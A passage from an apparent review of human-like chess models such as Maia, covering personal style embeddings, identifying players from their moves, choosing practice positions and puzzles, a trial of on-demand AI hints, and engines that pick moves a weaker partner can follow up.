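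*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a middle course between one network per player and one embedding per player. It adds 32 sets of small, shared adjustments to a Maia-like network, and each player has a style vector of 256 numbers that determines how to mix them. For 47,864 players with at least 1,000 games each, this raised accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. The method came within 1 percentage point of fine-tuning a separate network for each player, using about 1% of the computation.

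Style vectors from separate batches of one person's games were far more alike than vectors from different people, so they capture something stable about a player. Omi and colleagues also edited the vectors. They averaged those of players who made unusually heavy use of the bishop pair, subtracted the average for all players, and added the difference to other players' vectors. The predicted moves then used the bishop pair more, with modest effects on other features of play. Mixing in more of a stronger player's vector raised the winning rate roughly in proportion. A tutor could use this to generate a slightly stronger version of a pupil, although nothing in the experiment indicates that people improve in this way.

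A personal vector may add less when the general model is better. Tang and colleagues measured their gain over Maia-2, and Maia-3 has since beaten Maia-2 by more than that without a personal vector. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) combined Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations for players rated above 2500. In blitz games by players above 3000, the evaluations raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, and a personal vector of 32 numbers then added only 0.2 percentage points. Very strong players may be harder to tell apart, because they often agree on the best move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also failed to get their usual gain for grandmasters. Carlson's result therefore doesn't settle how much a personal vector would add to Maia-3 for a club player.

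### Judging a personal model

All these comparisons depend on accuracy, which *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticizes for penalizing a model that varies its moves as a person does. If a player recaptures with a pawn 60% of the time and a knight 40%, a model that always predicts the pawn is right 60% of the time, while one that picks at random in those proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), although it imitates the player perfectly.

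The paper proposes comparing whole distributions of moves with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here P is the player's distribution, Q is the model's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, the model that varies its moves scores 0 and the one that always chooses the pawn scores 0.24.

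The method pools all of a player's moves, because most positions occur only once and so give no distribution to compare. It describes each move by the board before and after it, compresses this description to a point on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into 225 cells. P and Q are the shares of moves that fall in each cell.

The researchers tested the measure on 16 famous 20th-century players, including Fischer and Kasparov. They gave each player a new embedding in Maia-2, froze the rest of the network, and then tried adding a tree search of 100 simulations.

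| Model | Accuracy | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, highest rating band | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| With a personal embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| With a personal embedding and search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |

The measure separates players. Two samples of one player's games never diverged by more than 0.069, while samples from two different players always diverged by at least 0.101. But its result for search is hard to accept. Jacob and colleagues found that a light search changes accuracy by a few points at most, so a fall of 19 points suggests that this search often chose moves the player would not have made. The paper itself warns that search may lower the divergence just by spreading moves more evenly over the map. Pooling also loses the link between each position and the move played in it, so a model could make the right mix of moves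 overall and still be wrong about which positions a pupil will mishandle.

Perplexity already meets the original objection for any model that gives probabilities, because it is lowest when those probabilities match how often the player chooses each move. The researchers needed another measure partly because a model with search added no longer gives comparable probabilities to score.

Another way to test personal models is to have them play each other. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) modeled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. The models then played thousands of games for each of the 28 pairings, and Hanna compared these with 1,609 real games between the same players. Personal embeddings made the share of wins, draws and losses more realistic but improved the choice of openings less. A second method, which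 adjusts the scores of the five likeliest moves for each player, did the reverse. With that method, matching each model to its real player gave more realistic openings than any of the other 40,319 ways of assigning models to players. A model can therefore resemble a player in one respect but not in another, and a tutor would need to test the one that matters for teaching, which is usually how well the model reproduces the player's errors.

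### Describing a player in words

A coach might prefer to describe a pupil in a sentence. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, built a model that accepts such a description. They froze one of Leela's networks and added a branch that takes text from a language model trained on chess. The branch adds a correction to each layer of the frozen network. They trained it on human games, each with a description that a program assembled from details in the game's record, such as the opening and the players' names, titles and ratings.

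A description helps when it contains information that a rating does not. On Lichess games with varied descriptions, UniMaia matched 55.9% of the players' moves, while Allie, which receives ratings and the time limit but no text, matched 53.9%. On a collection of mostly tournament games, UniMaia matched 61.6% and Allie 55.7%. But many of the descriptions named the opening, and the tests included the opening moves, so part of this advantage comes from descriptions that revealed moves the model was being tested on. On a blitz test with only standard details such as ratings and the time limit, UniMaia matched 55.5% and Allie 56.4%.

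None of this shows that UniMaia can use a description of someone's character. The model's download page on Hugging Face gives "A cautious club player is playing White" as a sample description, but the game records used in training include no measure of caution. The page also warns that similar phrasings can produce different predictions. For now, text looks more useful for requesting a practice opponent who plays a certain opening than for describing a pupil's weaknesses.

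### Identifying a player from the moves

A model that captures a player's habits can also help identify that player. A second study by McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), trained a network solely to identify players. The network converts each game into a list of 512 numbers, placing games by the same person close together and games by different people far apart. To identify an unknown player, the program averages the lists from 100 games and looks for the closest match among 100 known games from each candidate.

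With 2,844 candidates, the network identified the right player 98% of the time. Much of that came from habits in the opening, since a simple comparison of the first five moves was right 93% of the time. When the researchers removed everything before move 15, the simple method's accuracy fell to 24%, but the network was still right 86% of the time. The network's accuracy was lower with 41,184 candidates (54%) and with top-ranked players (31%). The larger system by Omi and colleagues identified 94.4% of players among 47,864, using whole games.

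Identification works so well because small differences accumulate. Suppose a personal model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anyone else's. Over 100 games, or about 4,000 moves, it gets about 2,200 right for its own player and 2,000 for another, while chance typically shifts either total by only about 32. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also derived a number of moves that is always enough to pick the right one of n players, with a probability of error of at most δ:

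m > (24 / ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

Here ε is the relative gain in accuracy, 0.1 in this example. For 400 players and a 10% chance of error, the formula gives about 20,000 moves, or 500 games. This is a conservative bound, and 100 games were enough in practice.

The main risk is to people who play under a second name, perhaps to try out new openings before a tournament, because a program could link their two accounts by their moves. Changing openings offers some protection. When the researchers split one person's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets looked as different as the games of two separate people. But few people would want to change how they play just to avoid recognition.

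Maia4All's matching network needs only 20 games to pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time. A tutoring service that keeps a personal model of each pupil therefore holds identifying data even if it deletes their names. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that an opponent could practice against a model of a particular person before playing them. The opponent would not need that person's permission, because Lichess publishes the games.

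## Choosing practice and feedback for a learner's level

A tutoring program has to select which of a learner's mistakes to teach. Stockfish can measure how much each mistake worsens the learner's position, but the worst ones aren't always the most useful to study, because the learner may rarely make them or only a master may be able to avoid them. The program also needs an estimate of how likely players of different strengths are to choose each move, which a human-move model can provide.

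### Expected loss

The two kinds of information combine in a simple formula:

L(r) = Σ P_r(m) × loss(m)

The sum covers every legal move m. P_r(m) is the probability that a player rated r chooses the move, and loss(m) is how many percentage points of win probability the move loses. L(r) is the average loss in the position among players rated r. A personal model could supply the probabilities for a particular learner.

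Suppose the learner is rated 1500 and the program is considering three invented positions. In one, the best move is to castle. Taking a poisoned pawn loses 40 points because it traps the queen, and retreating loses 5. Among players rated 1500, 20% castle, 50% take the pawn and 30% retreat, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 5 = 21.5 points. Among players rated 1900, 70% castle, 10% take the pawn and 20% retreat, so the expected loss is 5 points.

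The other two positions each have one good move, and missing it loses 30 points. In one, the good move is a deep sacrifice that hardly anyone near this level finds, while in the other it is a simple recapture.

| Position | Players who find the best move at 1500 | At 1900 | Expected loss at 1500 | At 1900 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sacrifice | 2% | 4% | 29.4 | 28.8 | 0.6 |
| Simple recapture | 97% | 99% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
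| Poisoned pawn | 20% | 70% | 21.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 |

The poisoned pawn looks like the best lesson, because the learner will probably go wrong there and somewhat stronger players usually don't. The learner can already play the recapture. A program that looked only for the positions where the learner loses the most would choose the deep sacrifice, but players rated 1900 lose almost as much there, so the learner is unlikely to master it soon. The formula also helps in choosing what to explain. Of the 16.5-point fall for the poisoned pawn, 16 points come from fewer players taking the pawn, so the lesson should be about the trapped queen.

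Choosing the position with the largest fall is an illustrative rule, and no published tool seems to use exactly this one. The rule assumes that a learner should next acquire whatever separates 1500-rated players from 1900-rated ones, which may not be how people learn.

The choice also depends on how far ahead the program plans. In the standard rating formula, gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of success by ten. A 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 10 to 4, or about 71%. The poisoned pawn follows this curve almost exactly. For positions on the curve, the success rate rises most over the next 400 points if it starts at 24%, and most over the next 100 points if it starts at 43%. Few learners gain 400 points quickly, so a program that plans for the next few months should probably choose easier positions than the poisoned pawn.

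### What Maia Chess offers

On the Maia Chess website, users can load a game or a single position and compare the two parts of this calculation, Stockfish's evaluations and the human-move model's predictions (Maia Chess, *Introducing Maia Platform v1*, 2025). The Moves by Rating graph plots how likely players at each level are to choose each candidate move. The Blunder Meter shows how likely players at a chosen rating are to play a good, acceptable or bad move. For the poisoned pawn, it might show 20% good, 30% acceptable and 50% bad at 1500. The Move Map plots each move's popularity against its quality.

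The tempting pawn move to b6, which the first Maias predicted up to a rating of about 1500, is a real example of what such a graph could show. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) explains that b6 attacks the black queen, but the queen captures on c5 and White loses most of a large advantage. The right move is to capture on a6, which forces open that side of the board, and the models for 1500 and above predicted it. A coach could use the position to teach a pupil rated 1400 to look for the opponent's best reply before making a threat.

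The site also has opening drills and puzzles. In a drill, the user picks the openings, the number of games and a Maia opponent, and starts from the position where the opening ends. Afterwards the site identifies the critical decisions and estimates the rating the user played at. After solving a puzzle or giving up, users can explore it with the same analysis tools.

The launch version used Maia-2. The site's front page, Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, now gives a rating range of 600 to 2600 on the Lichess scale, which covers near-beginners and masters. In *Introducing Maia-3*, Ashton Anderson (2026) announced on Lichess that the newest model is free and open source, so other developers can build it into their own tools.

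Most of these features leave the learner to decide what to study, and learners may decide badly. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, examined data on 52,000 players from a large online chess platform. The players were far more likely to seek AI feedback on their successes than on their failures. Feedback on failures raised their later performance, while feedback on successes lowered it. A program that showed learners their mistakes first would counteract this habit.

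### Selecting positions automatically

A small website called blunder.clinic already selects practice positions with an engine and a human-move model. Its developer explains the method in *blunder.clinic, dont blunder*. The program searches Lichess games by players rated about 1200, 1500 or 1800 for moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than about 14 percentage points. It keeps a position if Maia-2 gives the best move a high enough probability at that rating and gives the move actually played a probability above 5%. The second condition removes mouse slips and absurd moves made in a hurry.

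Users get six positions a day and must avoid blundering in each. Any move within 4 percentage points of the best one counts as correct. Unlike ordinary puzzles, the positions need not contain a winning tactic. The developer argues that people who know they are solving a puzzle look for checkmates and queen sacrifices, and that this habit can mislead them in real games.

The developer had to change the difficulty levels after testing them on players. The site originally labelled a position "hard" if Maia-2 gave the best move a probability below 25%, but even players rated above 2000 did not consistently get perfect scores on the sets for 1200-rated players. "Hard" now means a probability of 40% to 50%, and "easy" means above roughly 75%. The poisoned pawn, with a probability of 20%, would be too hard for the site.

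Maia-2's errors may explain part of this, because the site keeps only positions in which somebody blundered. Suppose Maia-2 gives the best move a 60% chance in two equally common kinds of position, but players find it 80% of the time in one kind and 40% in the other. They fail three times as often in the harder kind, so a collection of failures contains three harder positions for every easier one. On average, players would find the best move in those positions 50% of the time, not the 60% Maia-2 predicts. A program that searched thousands of positions for the largest fall in expected loss would have a similar problem, since some would rank highly only because the model had misjudged them. Testing the selected positions on a few people would expose many of these errors.

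Another developer's measure comes closer to expected loss but leaves out the learner's rating. Noobmasterplayer123, in *Extended Ease Metric*, adapts a formula by another Lichess blogger, matstc:

ease = 1 − Σ (P^1.5 × (Q_max − Q) / 2)^(1/3)

Q is the move's evaluation on a scale from −1 to +1, Q_max is the evaluation of the best move, and P is the probability from Leela's policy. A result near 1 means the position is easy. Leela's policy reflects the intuition of a very strong player, so the measure cannot distinguish what is hard for a player rated 1200 from what is hard for one rated 1800. Replacing Leela's policy with Maia-3's would fix this.

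The exponents also make the ease score depend on how players' errors are spread across moves. If 40% of players make one mistake that loses 20 percentage points, the ease is 0.63. If the same 40% divide equally among four mistakes that each lose 20 points, the ease drops to 0.26. The expected loss is 8 points in both cases. The formula may capture how confusing a position feels, but expected loss is easier to interpret. Noobmasterplayer123's version also counts only Stockfish's five best moves, to save computing time. It would therefore miss a popular blunder, which is what a teacher is looking for, whenever the position has five better moves.

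### Predicting how hard a puzzle is

Lichess rates each new puzzle by letting many people try it, which takes time. A model that could estimate the rating in advance would let a site offer the puzzle to suitable players immediately. A 2025 competition tested how well models can estimate these ratings. Zyśko, Ślęzak and colleagues report in *FedCSIS 2025 knowledgepit.ai Competition* that 42 teams submitted 1,185 solutions. The teams had about 4.5 million rated Lichess puzzles for training. For each puzzle, the organizers also supplied 22 Maia-2 estimates of the chance that players of different ratings would solve it, in rapid and in blitz.

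Björkqvist's winning method, described in *Estimating the Difficulty of Chess Puzzles*, runs each position in the puzzle's solution, up to the fifth move, through Maia-2 and records how unlikely the correct move was. A second network combines these results into one description of the whole puzzle, and a final layer turns it into a rating. Training adjusted every layer, including those of Maia-2. Björkqvist then combined the predictions of several such networks with the outputs of more than 20 other human-move models and engines, and with simple facts such as the number of possible checks.

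The competition scored teams by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. The winning score was 52,311, and its square root gives a typical error of about 229 rating points. The tenth-best team's typical error was about 261 points. When a program expects a learner to solve a puzzle half the time, an error of 229 points means the learner will solve it about 79% of the time if the puzzle is easier than predicted, or 21% if it is harder.

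Some of that error belongs to the puzzle ratings themselves. The organizers recruited players to solve the test puzzles, but some puzzles had as few as ten attempts. Errors were larger for puzzles whose ratings were less certain. On 50,000 puzzles from the main Lichess collection, Björkqvist's typical error was only 188 points. He also used these puzzles to test simpler versions of the method:

| Version | Mean squared error | Typical error |
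|---|---|---|
| Full combination of models | 35,400 | 188 points |
| One decision-tree model with all the information | 36,400 | 191 |
| Retrained Maia-2 alone | 40,800 | 202 |
| Decision-tree model without retrained Maia-2 | 52,600 | 229 |

The version in the last row still used the original Maias' probabilities for the correct moves and the organizers' 22 estimates. Its error was much larger than that of Maia-2 retrained on puzzle ratings, so a model that predicts moves in games well does not necessarily predict success on puzzles well. People solving a puzzle know that a strong move exists and can take their time to find it. They also have to play several correct moves in a row. A player with a 70% chance of finding each of three moves has about a 34% chance of finding all three.

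Predictions were least accurate for puzzles rated below 1000 or above 2400, so beginners get less reliable estimates than club players. The organizers also asked the teams to mark the 10% of puzzles whose predictions they trusted least, and the team that did this best was not the most accurate overall. A tutoring site could use these marks to decide which new puzzles to test on people before assigning them to learners.

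A puzzle rating is also a single number, based on the assumption that a player's chance of solving the puzzle rises with their rating along a standard curve. A human-move model can estimate that chance separately at each rating level, which is useful when a puzzle doesn't fit the curve. For example, some traps catch almost everyone rated below 1600 and almost nobody rated above it.

### Testing the "next level" idea on networks

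Experiments on neural networks give some support to the idea that problems just above a learner's level make the best practice. In *Level Up*, Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026) looked for transitional positions, which Maia-2 gets wrong when set below a certain rating and right when set at or above it. Their definition uses only whether Maia-2's answer is right or wrong, so it ignores the difference between a 5% and a 45% chance of finding the move.

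Inamdar and colleagues used Maia-2 at its weakest setting as the learner and trained copies of it on transitional puzzles in different orders. The copy that went from the lowest level up did better than copies that saw the puzzles in random order, in reverse, or sorted by human rating or solution length. When they trained copies on positions from ordinary games instead, the one that followed the upward order again did best and reached 35.5% accuracy on puzzles. They found the same advantage for language models learning to solve school arithmetic problems.

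In a more direct test, they trained Maia-2 at each setting on puzzles from a single level, then measured its success on puzzles from the level just above the setting. Training on puzzles from that next level almost always worked best. This is partly expected, because the test puzzles came from the same level. The result does not establish that next-level puzzles are best for general improvement.

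It is also unclear how closely these levels match human skill levels. The average human rating of the transitional puzzles rises only from 1525 at the lowest level to 1646 at the highest, although the Maia-2 settings for those two levels are about 800 points apart.

Maia-2 may also be unusually easy to train. Jiao and colleagues found that it still represents threats at the low skill settings where it doesn't respond to them, so training may only teach it to use information it already has. A human beginner may first have to learn to recognize the threats.

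### Practice opponents

Learners can also practice by playing whole games against a human-move model. A superhuman engine wins every game, and a weakened one makes mistakes that people seldom make. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) adds that players who train with computers see fewer blunders, because machines don't have the lapses in concentration that make people blunder. Winning against people depends partly on noticing and punishing these blunders.

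*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites evidence that training with ordinary chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. An 11-point gain raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. There seems to be no comparable figure for human-like opponents, so it is plausible but unproven that training with them helps more.

A bot that samples its moves is better for practice in punishing blunders, because one that always plays the most popular move won't make the less common blunders. Learners should also choose a Maia bot by its actual Lichess rating, not the number in its name.

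Tang and colleagues ran the one randomized trial of the Maia bots. It compared rematch rates, which were 41.2% for Maia-2 and 40.3% for the older Maias, so it measured only whether people wanted to keep playing. Clearly distinguishing a difference of 0.9 percentage points from chance would take about 23,000 games in each group. Even a large difference would not show that anyone had learned more, since people may enjoy an opponent who teaches them nothing. Both groups also played human-like bots, so the trial does not compare such bots with Stockfish. Tang and colleagues write that developing learning aids was outside the scope of their work and that Maia-2 cannot yet replace skilled human coaches.

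### Trials with human learners

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have given learners a Maia-based teaching tool and then tested their play. Some studies have tested people after other kinds of computer-assisted chess practice. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), for example, learners practiced two basic tactics, forks and pins, and then took a test. The researchers wrote the explanations for the recommended moves themselves and varied them.

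The closest evidence comes from a trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani with 216 chess club members. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants had at least a year of training, and about half were 18 or younger. They trained at home for 12 weeks alongside their usual coaching. The project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, says they played against an engine calibrated to their level but does not name the engine.

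At critical moments, the program alerted every participant that the position contained an important opportunity, without showing the move. After the participant moved, it either confirmed the choice or showed the best move with an explanation. A randomly chosen group could also press a button to see the best move whenever they wanted.

Letting learners request moves with a button greatly reduced how much they learned. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that performance without assistance improved by 64% in the group with alerts only and by 30% in the group with the button. People with the button requested about 5 moves per game in the first week and 11 by the last, although many knew it was bad for them. Stronger players were not protected from the effect, but more motivated players were affected somewhat less. The gap was still there in follow-up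 tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

The group with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this difference would cut the gain from 64% to about 49%. That explains less than half of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from what the participants did during their games.

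Most of the harm came from requests for the answer to problems that were difficult but within the participant's reach. Revealing the answer to a trivial problem, or one far beyond the participant, made little difference. In the invented example, a learner would lose little by seeing the deep sacrifice or the simple recapture, but revealing the best move in the poisoned-pawn position would spoil the most promising lesson of the three. A human-move model could estimate which positions fall in this middle range and hide their answers until the learner has tried to find them.

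The trial did not test whether using a model to match the material to the learner helps, because both groups had the same engine, calibration and alerts. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than students who had not used the platform, but those students were outside the study, and the participants may have been keener from the start.

The researchers' advice to designers seems to conflict on one point. INSEAD Knowledge recommends limiting help on problems within the learner's reach and allowing it freely elsewhere, while Knowledge at Wharton suggests that designers consider offering help only on problems within reach. The advice probably differs because the kinds of help differ. Both groups improved with alerts that something important was happening, which left learners to find the move themselves, whereas a button that reveals the move removes that work. Knowledge at Wharton also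 suggests making learners wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests per session, so that they try the problem first.

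## Choosing strong moves that a weaker player can follow up

A program has to choose which good move to show a learner. In the Lichess sample game, Black missed the follow-up to a sound pawn push, so a slightly worse move with an easier continuation might have been better advice. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) similarly concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for people and need adapting to weaker players. To adapt them, a developer first needs a way to measure whether a move suits a weaker player.

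Hamade and colleagues proposed that a strong move is intelligible to a weaker player if that player can take over afterwards and still do well. They call an engine's ability to produce such moves skill compatibility. The test depends only on results, so a move can be intelligible in this sense even if the player can't explain it.

### Two team games

Hamade and colleagues built the test into two chess variants. In each, teams of two programs play, one strong and one weak. Maia 1100 is the weak partner on both teams. Leela is the strong partner on one team, and the engine being tested is the strong partner on the other. Since the weak partners are identical, a score above 50% for the tested engine's team means the engine is a better partner for Maia than Leela is.

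In the first variant, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, so the strong partner can't rely on playing its own follow-up. Maia has a 50% chance of making the team's next move and an 87.5% chance of making at least one of the next three. A brilliant sacrifice is a bad idea if Maia may have to make the next move and can't play the right continuation.

The second variant, hand and brain, is popular among human players. The strong partner, the brain, names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner, the hand, chooses a move with that type of piece. Maia is the hand, so it makes every move, and the strong partner can only narrow its choice. Naming the knight prevents a blunder with the queen, but Maia may still put the knight on the wrong square.

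### Three strong partners

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of strong partner, each using Maia differently. One runs a tree search over Maia's policy, so it examines the moves that 1100-rated players tend to make. Leela's search spends little time on such players' mistakes because it concentrates on moves that a very strong network rates highly.

Another engine is a version of Leela retrained in team play alongside Maia. The result of a team game depends on Maia's moves as well as Leela's, so training favors moves that lead to positions Maia handles well. The network stores what it learns about Maia in its parameters.

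The look-ahead partner calculates the effect of Maia's moves explicitly. For each move it could make, it considers what might happen over the next few plies and averages the team's chance of winning. In the coin game, with one reply by the opponents and one follow-up by its own team, the calculation for a move m is in essence:

score(m) = Σ R(r) × Σ F(f) × w(m, r, f)

The first sum covers the opponents' replies r, and the second covers the follow-ups f. R(r) is half the probability that Leela would choose the reply plus half the probability that Maia would, because either might get the turn. F(f) is the same kind of average for the strong partner and its Maia teammate. The last factor, w, is a strong engine's estimate of the team's chance of winning from the resulting position. The partner plays the move with the highest score.

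Suppose the partner can choose among three invented moves:

- A sacrifice leads to a 68% chance of winning with the right follow-up and 28% without it. The strong partner always finds the follow-up and Maia finds it 40% of the time, so the team finds it 70% of the time.
- A quiet move leads to 64% with the best follow-up and 60% with any other sensible one. Maia finds the best one half the time, so the team finds it 75% of the time.
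- A trap leads to 60% if the opponents avoid it and 90% if they fall into it. Leela always avoids it and Maia falls into it 60% of the time, so the opposing team falls into it 30% of the time. Any follow-up is easy.

The sacrifice is worth 0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 28 = 56%, and the quiet move is worth 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 60 = 63%. The table shows how the ranking depends on whose mistakes the calculation includes.

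| Move | Nobody's mistakes | Own partner's only | Weak opponent's only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 68% | 56% | 68% | 56% |
| Quiet move | 64% | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| Trap | 60% | 60% | 69% | 69% |

An ordinary engine would choose the sacrifice. A partner that allows for Maia's mistakes on its own side would choose the quiet move, although it is objectively 4 points worse. The trap comes out best in the complete calculation, although it is the worst of the three moves against perfect play.

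For hand and brain, the corresponding score for naming a piece type p is:

score(p) = Σ P(m | p) × w(m)

The sum covers the legal moves with that type of piece, and P(m | p) is the probability that Maia chooses the move m after the partner names p. Suppose the best move is a knight move worth 75%, but Maia would play it only half the time and otherwise play a knight move worth 35%. Naming the knight is then worth 55%. If every likely rook move is worth between 60% and 68%, the partner should name the rook.

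The look-ahead is short, and the evaluation w at the end of it again assumes strong play. A difficulty that Maia would face ten moves later therefore doesn't affect the score.

### Helping a partner and trapping an opponent

All three kinds of partner did better than Leela in the team games, although they are weaker at ordinary chess. The contrast is greatest for the look-ahead partner. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team in the coin game, but alone it scored only 14% against Leela at ordinary chess. By the standard rating formula, it is about 120 points stronger than Leela as Maia's partner and about 315 points weaker on its own. Playing strength and skill compatibility are therefore different abilities, at least in these games.

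However, most of the look-ahead partner's advantage came from choosing moves that the weak player on the other team, also a Maia, would answer badly, rather than from making the game easier for its own Maia. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects by testing restricted versions of the partner. A version that only helped its own Maia scored 57.0%, and a version that only tried to induce mistakes by the opposing Maia scored 62.5%.

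The two gains, 7.0 and 12.5 percentage points, add up to more than the full version's 16.5. This is expected, because the most helpful move and the best trap are often different, as in the invented example, and the partner can play only one. The 7.0-point gain is the relevant one for a teacher, and it corresponds to about 50 rating points, a modest improvement over Leela's moves.

Trapping also works against people, and Leela's developers have taken it much further. In odds games, the engine starts without one of its pieces and has to rely on its opponent's mistakes to win. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes networks that learned from games between Leela, playing without a knight, and an engine that imitated strong human play. Hamade and colleagues retrained Leela in a similar way, but alongside the human-like engine Maia instead of against it. In an unofficial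 match at 15 minutes per side plus 10 seconds a move, the new network played without a knight against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2.

At a November 2025 event with long time limits, Leela played 31 games without a rook against players with an average official rating of 2166. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes the wins to positions so complicated that even masters eventually overlooked something. The five people who beat Leela simplified into winning endgames. Prize money was at stake, and most of the players were young and may have been stronger than their ratings.

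More calculation can make an engine worse at odds games, in which it starts without a piece. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that Leela's ordinary search improved its play without a rook only up to about 10,000 positions per move, and without a queen only up to about 800. Beyond that, it chose moves more like those of the strongest engines in normal chess, which are weaker at odds. This is probably because a deeper search finds the correct answer to each trap and rejects the trap, even though a person would probably have missed it. A modified search that avoids this problem added about 150 rating points against people online.

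### Partners other than Maia 1100

Maia 1100 predicts the most popular move of a whole group, so a partner that suits it might not suit any particular person. Hamade and colleagues therefore also formed teams with 23 models of individual players, each made by training Maia further on one person's games. The median score against Leela's team was 53.3%, and 18 of the 23 scored significantly above 50%. If there were no real advantage, about one would be expected to do so by chance under a standard significance test. The typical gain is small, about one extra point in every 30 games.

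The partners' advantage with Maia 1100 did not carry over to a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength, which makes different mistakes. A partner that protects its teammate from one pattern of errors offers little protection from another. The engine therefore needs a model of how its teammate plays, because a rating alone is not enough to choose suitable moves.

A more serious limitation is that none of the partners in these experiments were people. The look-ahead partner predicted Maia's moves using Maia itself, so in the main test its model of the student was exact. No tutor could model a pupil that exactly. Maia's first choice matches a real player's move only about half the time, and some of the gain would disappear if the partner's predictions were that uncertain.

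The games may also lead Maia into positions that human players at its level rarely reach. In the coin game, much stronger engines make about half the moves, and Maia may not still play like an 1100-rated person in the resulting positions.

### A team of Maia and Leela

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein examined both the value of knowing one's teammates and this doubt about unfamiliar positions. A "centaur" is a team in which a person and a chess program analyze together and the person makes the final decision. Such teams consistently took first place in a series of online tournaments between 2005 and 2008, even though programs were already superhuman.

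*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two ways such a team can succeed. The machine has augmented the person if the team plays better than the person alone, and the team has achieved synergy if it also plays better than the machine alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for synergy in a simulated team, with Maia 1900 in place of the person.

Maia and Leela each recommended a move without using search. If the moves differed, a manager chose which one the team played. In the first experiment, the team used an early version of Leela that was about as strong as Maia and played 1,000 games against a shallow version of Stockfish.

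| Player or team | Score against Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia 1900 alone | 40.0% |
| Team with a Stockfish manager that looks one ply ahead | 47.8% |
| Team with the best Stockfish manager | 50.1% |
| Team with a manager trained on results | 54.4% |
| Team with a manager that can simulate the rest of the game | 79.9% |

All of these managers produced synergy, but superhuman chess knowledge added surprisingly little. A Stockfish manager that searched 15 plies deep would have scored 94.2% choosing its own moves, but no Stockfish manager got the team above 50.1% when restricted to Maia's and Leela's recommendations. Stockfish evaluates each recommendation as if it could play the rest of the game freely, when its later moves must also come from Maia and Leela. The same problem arises when an engine recommends a move to a club player.

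The trained manager did better, although it started with no knowledge of chess and received only the position, not the recommended moves. It learned from game results which teammate's move to choose in each position. Shoresh and Loewenstein found that its network paid more attention to pieces under attack than to other pieces, so it had learned something about chess. They found no sign that it was predicting Maia's or Leela's moves. Simple features of the position, such as the amount of material or the number of legal moves, explained its choices only when combined in complicated ways, so a person could not easily turn them into advice.

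The manager in the last row shows how much a team could gain from accurate predictions of its own play. It simulated the rest of the game after each recommendation, using models of the players. Nobody could use it in a real game, because it also had full access to how the opponent chose moves. Some of its advantage must come from predicting the opponent, as with the look-ahead partner's traps.

Synergy faded as the gap between the teammates grew. Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three stronger versions of Leela, each against a stronger opponent. The Stockfish manager and the trained manager both still improved on Leela alone at the smallest gap, but neither did at the two larger ones. The simulating manager still achieved large gains by choosing the weaker player's move on rare occasions. The weaker player can apparently make a few important contributions, but they are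 hard to recognize in advance.

To check whether Maia still played like a person in these games, Shoresh and Loewenstein collected 10,000 positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed. They looked for human biases described in a book on overlooked chess moves. Maia chose captures and checks more often than Leela, which fits a human preference for forceful moves. It also castled more and developed its knights, bishops and queen more, as chess clubs teach. The evidence for geometric biases was mixed. People are said to overlook backward moves and moves on the edges of the board. Maia played fewer moves on the edges than Leela but did not avoid backward moves.

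So Maia kept most of the biases, which is moderately reassuring about its use in team games. However, the comparison was with Leela, not with people in the same positions. It shows that Maia differs from Leela mostly in the ways people do, but not that its predictions are as accurate in team games as in ordinary ones.

### Tests with people

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026), published two years after Hamade and colleagues' paper, reports the closest test of the idea on real players. The researchers compared moves suited to a player's level with Stockfish's moves. They retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from human blitz games, with the players' ratings as an input. The network's policy output predicts a person's move, and its value output predicts the result if people with those ratings finish the game.

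The value makes a separate look-ahead unnecessary. If V is the expected result when the person chooses the next move and Q(m) is the expected result after the move m, the benefit of recommending m is

gain(m) = Q(m) − V

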